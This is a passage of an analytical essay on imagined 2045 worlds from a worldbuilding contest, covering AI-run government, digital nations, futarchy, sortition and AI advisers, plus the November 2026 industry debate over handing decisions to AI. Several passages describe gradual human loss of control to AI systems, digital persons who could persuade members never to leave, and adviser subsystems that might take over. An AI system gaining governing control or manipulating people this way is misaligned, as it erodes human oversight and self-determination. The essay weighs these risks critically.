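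Leaving the system would be even harder. Some people in "Core Central" oppose integration and want independent, less intelligent local AI. Riesen asked whether they would find room for themselves or die out. The guests said that ideally the world would deal with whatever made them unhappy, but that not everyone can be happy all the time, that countries have secessionist movements today, and that this was a problem "further down the road". They also suggested that a person could move somewhere with less data collection, but it is hard to see where that would be by 2043, when every government uses the system.

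A country that wanted to leave would need officials who still knew how to run its services, and a local AI good enough to help them. It could keep both in reserve, but would have to pay for them every year while its neighbours spent the money on something else. The pressure that made it join would also push it to gradually give them up. Countries would have a freer choice if they voted before they depended on the system, and set a date to vote again.

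### The argument in November 2026

AI company leaders argued publicly about some of this in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her sources described a consensus among some employees, who reasoned that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. The guests on "Core Central" had expected governments to adopt their system for much the same reason.

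Alexandr Wang of Meta had written a few days earlier that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Axios the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that it might make decisions faster but that this wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

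Amodei also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). He had mixed views on letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that he did not address his own earlier remarks. In a February interview, he had argued that people will "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake.

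An AI that drives a car is clearly completing a task rather than governing, but the difference is harder to see in "Core Central". The system takes on health, then education, then the analysis of new laws, and each looks like one more task that it does better than officials. Together these tasks make up much of what a government does, and nobody votes on the whole arrangement until 2045. A rule against AI governance would have to limit how many public tasks one system could take on, or require officials who could refuse its advice and manage without it.

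Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks much of the industry already expects AI to take increasing control of governments and companies. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a less formal loss of control, in which nobody understands finance or politics within twenty years. The voters of "Core Central" are close to that point. Before voting on a world government, most of them would have to ask an Avatar to find out how the cores made decisions.

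## What replaced the nation state in the decentralised worlds?

In "Digital Nations", people can belong to several countries at once, join new ones by applying and resign when they like, because many of these countries exist mostly online. Physical states also survive, and people still have to live in a physical place.

Conrad Whitaker and Tracey Kamande, two of the three creators of this imagined world, told the Future of Life Institute how digital nations begin there. Rising seas drive most Tongans from their islands, but they want to remain one people. The United Nations recognises Tonga as a digital nation, which can issue passports and its own currency without any land. Other online communities then ask for the same status.

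Whitaker expected these communities to grow out of ordinary clubs and Facebook groups. A club that organises well might create a digital coin that only its members can spend, and outsiders might start dealing with it as they would with a government. He thought 200 powerful digital nations by 2045 was probably too many, and expected a range from hobby groups to something like states. He said the idea "doesn't seem too far fetched", given what rising seas are already doing to Pacific islands.

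The Tongan part of the story is easier to believe than the rest. Other governments have dealt with Tonga for decades, and Whitaker imagined them feeling a duty to treat it fairly. They would feel no such duty to a club, and might lose taxpayers by recognising one. Existing states decide who joins them, so they could accept Tonga and refuse the clubs.

### Tuvalu and the network state

Less than a year after the contest announced its winners, Tonga's neighbour Tuvalu said it planned to become the world's first digital nation. The team hadn't known about the plan until Riesen told them. He called the resemblance "strikingly on point" but heartbreaking, and Kamande was sad that it had happened so fast.

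Tuvalu has about 12,000 people, and the sea could cover its atolls within a century, according to Global Voices' *Tuvalu aims to become a ‘Digital Nation’ amid rising sea levels* (2026). The country has made a 3D scan of all 124 of its islands and islets and begun installing two submarine cables. It is also exploring a digital identity system that would let Tuvaluans abroad take part in national life, according to Belshaw's *Tuvalu's Digital Twin*. Its ambassador, Tapugao Falefou, was still presenting the project at a conference in Dallas in April 2026. Tonga's prime minister attended, according to the United Nations' *Digital Sovereignty and the Future of Nationhood* (2026).

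The law has moved in Tuvalu's favour, though not because of the scan. In a treaty that came into force in 2024, Australia agreed that Tuvalu's statehood would continue despite rising seas. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that an established state doesn't necessarily stop being a state if it loses one of the elements that made it one. Both developments help an existing country keep its status but are no help to an online group that has never been a country, so Tuvalu's case supports the first half of the team's story much better than the second.

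Estonia is closer to the second half. Since 2014 it has offered e-residency, a digital identity that lets foreigners run a business there from abroad, and more than 100,000 people have signed up, according to e-Residency's *What makes a digital nation*. They joined by choice, and many have never visited. But they aren't citizens, and an ordinary state with territory and police sets the terms.

Riesen also compared the idea to *The Network State*, a book that the American investor Balaji Srinivasan published shortly after the contest closed. It describes how an online community could gain enough credibility for countries to treat it as a state. Whitaker read it only after finishing the entry. His team had reached the idea by asking what a well-organised online group would want next, and he said Srinivasan took it further than they did. The communities in Srinivasan's book also buy scattered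 pieces of land, where they can put a school or a clinic but must follow the laws of the country the land is in.

### What happens when members can leave

Whitaker told Riesen that even a gang can provide some government services if it has a monopoly on violence, but his digital nations have no such monopoly. If a member of one nation cheats a member of another, they need a court that both accept, and somebody has to take the money if the cheat won't pay. The cheat could also resign from their nation. Neither guest explained who would run the court or take the money, but it would most likely be the physical state where the cheat lives.

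Taxes raise a similar problem. Easy exit protects people from a bad government, but it also lets them avoid paying for others. In an example the guests didn't use, a digital nation of 100 people pays for its members' health care. Ten are ill and cost $1,000 each, so everyone pays $100. Then half of the 90 healthy members leave for a nation that accepts only healthy people. The 55 who remain must pay about $182 each, which gives the other healthy members a reason to leave too. This is less of a problem in physical states, because moving is expensive and most people can't choose their citizenship.

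The same freedom makes AI hard to govern. A nation that restricted its AI would lose members who wanted a more powerful one, so nations competing for members might relax their rules. Whitaker said the team needed something to prevent a runaway increase in computing power, and their story relies on the character of its AIs. These "digital persons" are modelled on biological brains, and people raise them in nurseries rather than train them on data. They avoid upgrading themselves quickly because it disturbs their sense of who they are, and thinking too fast makes them anxious. This safeguard works only if every nation raises its digital persons in the same way, and nobody in the story has the authority to require that.

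Some digital persons start their own nations. In the team's video, Kamande plays Mama Akili, a digital person who invites people to join her nation. Whitaker stressed that Mama Akili persuades people without coercing them. Riesen asked what weaknesses digital persons might have as leaders, but the guests talked mostly about digital persons' good intentions. Digital persons see humans as something like their parents and want to live among other moral beings.

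An invitation people can refuse is much better than conquest. But the digital persons in this world have also advanced moral knowledge, and may be far better at arguing than the people they recruit. A founder who always knew how to persuade members to stay could keep them in the nation for life without ever forbidding them to leave.

### Betting on laws

"Peace Through Prophecy" keeps its countries but changes how they make decisions. In 2024 China encourages local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. Some provinces go further and use AI to set certain tax rates or weigh the costs and benefits of a policy. These provinces grow faster, so their neighbours copy them, and then rival countries do. Wagner calls this an "arms race" in better government. Each reform makes the next easier, because a government with better forecasts can see which other reforms would help.

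Prediction markets are the most important of these reforms. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, and the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson* describes how their bets produce a running estimate of its probability. Suppose a contract pays $1 if unemployment falls next year and trades at $0.70. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% expects to make an average of $0.10 per contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. People who think the chance is below 70% sell, which pushes it down. The price therefore works as an estimate of 70% from people who lose money if they are wrong.

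In Wagner's version of the United States, these markets determine which laws pass. People still elect Congress, but instead of passing laws or budgets directly, it debates what the country should aim for and combines measures such as life expectancy, social trust and national income into a single index. Traders then forecast whether each proposed law would raise or lower the index. A law with a good forecast passes automatically, as long as it respects people's rights and is easy to understand.

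This system is called futarchy, and its main difficulty is that most laws have small, slow effects. A law on school meals might add a few weeks to average life expectancy in forty years. Prices could easily move more than that in a day for unrelated reasons, hiding the law's effect. Traders would also wait years for their money. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in twenty years is worth about $0.38 today, so few people would tie up their savings to correct a small error. Futarchy suits decisions with large, quick results, such as whether to replace the head of a failing agency.

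Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, argues in Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy Futurism* that it faces another obstacle, because people resist it more when much of their power and prestige comes from making decisions. Early prediction markets did best at jobs such as replacing focus groups, where managers had little pride at stake. Members of Congress have a great deal of pride at stake, and Wagner's system would require them to give up voting on laws. Vaintrob's *Issues with Futarchy* (2021) concluded that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, shouldn't spend any of them on promoting futarchy.

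Wagner's story also depends on forecasting to improve relations between countries, because better forecasts help the superpowers agree on alignment. *Possible worlds after prediction take off* found no strong evidence that AI forecasting would dramatically change how states treat each other, though it might gradually make cooperation easier. It also suggested that forecasting could cause turmoil in democracies in the short term and give authoritarian governments an advantage.

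Betting on public events has become a large business through the platforms Kalshi and Polymarket. In March 2026 Simon Johnson and Gary Gensler discussed on MIT's *Power and Consequences* whether these markets serve an economic purpose or are just gambling. Goodell Ugalde argued in *How Markets Price Reality* that they create a problem for public institutions by attaching money to elections, wars and court rulings. An official who knows about a decision in advance can bet on it, and one who makes the decision can choose the outcome that pays. In January 2026 Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill to stop federal officials from trading on inside knowledge of government policy. Futarchy would need much stronger rules, because every law would have a market worth manipulating.

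### Cities, proxies and small donations

Wagner would rather test such ideas on a small scale than wait for national governments to adopt them. He thinks the response to Covid-19 showed how badly existing institutions cope with a danger that experts had predicted for decades. In his view, people who want better government put too much effort into gaining influence inside prestigious institutions. He wants others to build new institutions where they can try stranger ideas. In a comment on organisations that test new forms of democracy, he also wrote that new cities could put "competitive pressure on existing countries" to serve their citizens better.

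These would be charter cities, which have partial legal independence and can write many of their own rules. By 2045 his world has them across Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. The real example he gives is Próspera in Honduras. If a city there tried a new way of licensing doctors, other places could copy it if it went well, and any damage would be limited to that city.

But a charter city has only the independence that its host country allows. The Honduran Congress repealed the law behind Próspera in April 2022, a month before Wagner published his post, and the country's Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024. Many Hondurans had objected to giving investors part of Honduras's sovereignty. The experiments are also hard to interpret because people choose to move to these cities, and a city that attracts young engineers may grow quickly under almost any rules.

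Wagner's post also recommends liquid democracy. Schneier (2023) explains in *December’s Reimagining Democracy Workshop* that this system gives everyone a vote on every question, which they can either use or lend to somebody they trust. A voter could lend her vote on hospitals to a nurse she knows and keep her vote on schools. This gives people a say without expecting them to study every issue.

If a few popular people collect most of the votes, lending votes can make a group less wise even as it makes every voter feel better represented. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they all lend their votes, in roughly equal numbers, to three experts who are each right 70% of the time, also independently. The majority of the experts will be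 right only about 78% of the time. Real voters don't make independent mistakes, so the advantage of numbers is smaller than this.

In quadratic funding, citizens donate to libraries, parks and small businesses, and a public fund adds to their donations. In Wagner's world the money usually comes from taxes on land. The formula takes the square root of each donation, adds the roots and squares the total. If nine people give $1 each, the roots add up to 9, so the project gets $81, of which the public fund pays $72. If one person gives $9, the root is 3 and the project gets $9, with nothing from the fund. The formula therefore favours projects that many people want over those that one rich person wants. The economist Glen Weyl, one of its inventors, discussed it under its earlier name, liberal radicalism, in 80,000 Hours' *Glen Weyl on radical institutional reforms*.

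Somebody with $9 can cheat this system by opening nine accounts, giving $1 from each to her own project and collecting $81. To stop her, the city must check that every donor is a different person, so donations can no longer be anonymous. Even then, nine friends could agree to support each other's projects. The system works best in a town where people know each other, or where the public fund is too small to be worth cheating for.

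### Lawmakers chosen by lot

In "AI for the People", the United States and the United Kingdom replace elected lawmakers with committees chosen by lot, a method called sortition. Chi Rainer Bornfree, one of its creators, told the Future of Life Institute that Americans already trust this method to choose juries, and that ancient Athenians would have considered elections a form of oligarchy. A lottery brings in people who would never run for office. Bornfree also expects AI to do many jobs and a basic income to support people, which would leave them time to serve.

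Larger random committees represent the country more reliably. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a random committee of 12 has a 28% chance of including nobody from that minority. For a committee of 200, the chance is less than one in a billion. Small committees are cheaper and make discussion easier, but to be fair they would need quotas, or there would have to be a great many committees.

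Riesen worried about expertise, since most people have never studied economics in detail. Bornfree said Plato had made the same objection when he argued that an army should get its ships from a shipbuilder. Bornfree replied that there may be one best way to build a ship, but most political questions, even in economics, have no single best answer. Bornfree added that people learn politics by doing it, and that committees could hear from experts as the Senate does.

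This is a good answer for questions about values, such as how much to tax the rich. It is weaker for questions about facts, such as how a tax would affect employment, because the committee has to rely on whoever briefs it. Alex Guerrero, who has proposed separate random legislatures for single issues, raised this problem on the University of Virginia School of Law's *Free Range Podcast*. He would have members learn from experts, advocates and people with a stake in the issue, but he acknowledged that this leaves questions about how much influence the speakers would have. Riesen suggested that AI could choose the information, and Bornfree agreed, provided that it became less likely to make things up. But an AI would have more influence over the law than any lobbyist if it briefed every committee.

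Sortition has more of a track record than the other ideas on the podcast. The OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies worldwide by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*, which argues that such assemblies should also help shape AI. Most of them advise elected politicians, who can ignore their advice. They have not shown how a randomly selected committee behaves when its decision is final and companies have billions of dollars at stake.

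Bornfree's team handles AI separately, putting the main servers on an orbiting station modelled on the International Space Station so that no country has them on its soil. A country that controlled the rockets could still reach the servers before any other. The AI also lives partly in implants in people's brains, which is supposed to give it a reason to keep the planet habitable. When Riesen asked why it wouldn't consider itself to live only in orbit, Bornfree said it would enjoy what human senses gave it.

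### When companies do the work

"Computing Counsel" leaves some traditional work of government to the market. Everyone has AI advisers. Before someone buys a product, their adviser asks other people's advisers how satisfied their owners were with it, without learning who those owners are, and estimates how likely its own owner is to be happy. Advertising stops working, bad products stop selling, and a small firm can compete with a giant if it makes better products. The advisers also watch each other and punish any that behave badly. Each adviser is made up of several smaller systems that compete to control it. Mark L, one of the creators, told the Future of Life Institute that keeping one of these systems from taking over would need well-designed feedback, which he didn't think he could design himself.

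He also gave an example of how advisers that share information might do harm. A man eats garlic for lunch, and his friends' advisers each estimate a 1% chance of an unpleasant meeting. They all steer their owners away from him, so nobody will see him and he doesn't know why. Each adviser's choice is reasonable for its owner, but together they punish the man without a hearing, an appeal or even the published rule that a government would need.

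The companies do one public service out of self-interest, which is to lobby for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Poor people have too little money to buy much more from them, and the companies hope they will spend the payments on their products. Mark L imagined a company that made up 20% of the economy but expected to collect 40% of the payments. If companies funded the scheme in proportion to their size, this one would pay in $20 of every $100 and expect $40 back in sales.

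But if the company keeps ten cents of each dollar of sales as profit, the $40 in sales earns it only $4, and it has spent $20 to get those sales. It would need to keep more than half of every dollar to make a gain. Some software companies might manage this, but a supermarket couldn't. Mark L also said that the plan fails if only one company is left, since it would have no rivals to take money from. And the companies still need a government to lobby, because they can't tax each other.

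Government is much weaker in "Hall of Mirrors", the world that keeps its one AGI in quarantine. Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart are almost the only American organisations that can still act on a large scale. Elected officials influence their supporters instead of passing laws, and most decisions are local. The dollar collapses in the 2030s, and most people owe more than they own but still get credit as a matter of policy. Michael Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that essential workers and a few well-run companies keep food and goods moving, while most of the supposed economy is a political fight over who gets money.

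Vassar described this as "a continuation of the trend that we're already on". He thought the American government had used up an enormous amount of public trust during the pandemic, and that the effective part of its response had mostly been printing money and encouraging people to conform. But the government also paid for vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, which no company would have done alone on that scale. The loss of trust may make it harder for the government to do this again, while companies may remain unwilling to do it instead.

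Vassar doesn't expect every state to decay. His China keeps shared values and a shared power structure, runs clean and highly automated factories, and has a life expectancy well over 100. Riesen asked what reforms could make Western systems as resilient, and Vassar said he had already put all the reforms he had into the story. Americans in his world who dislike how Walmart runs things can stop shopping there but can't vote it out.
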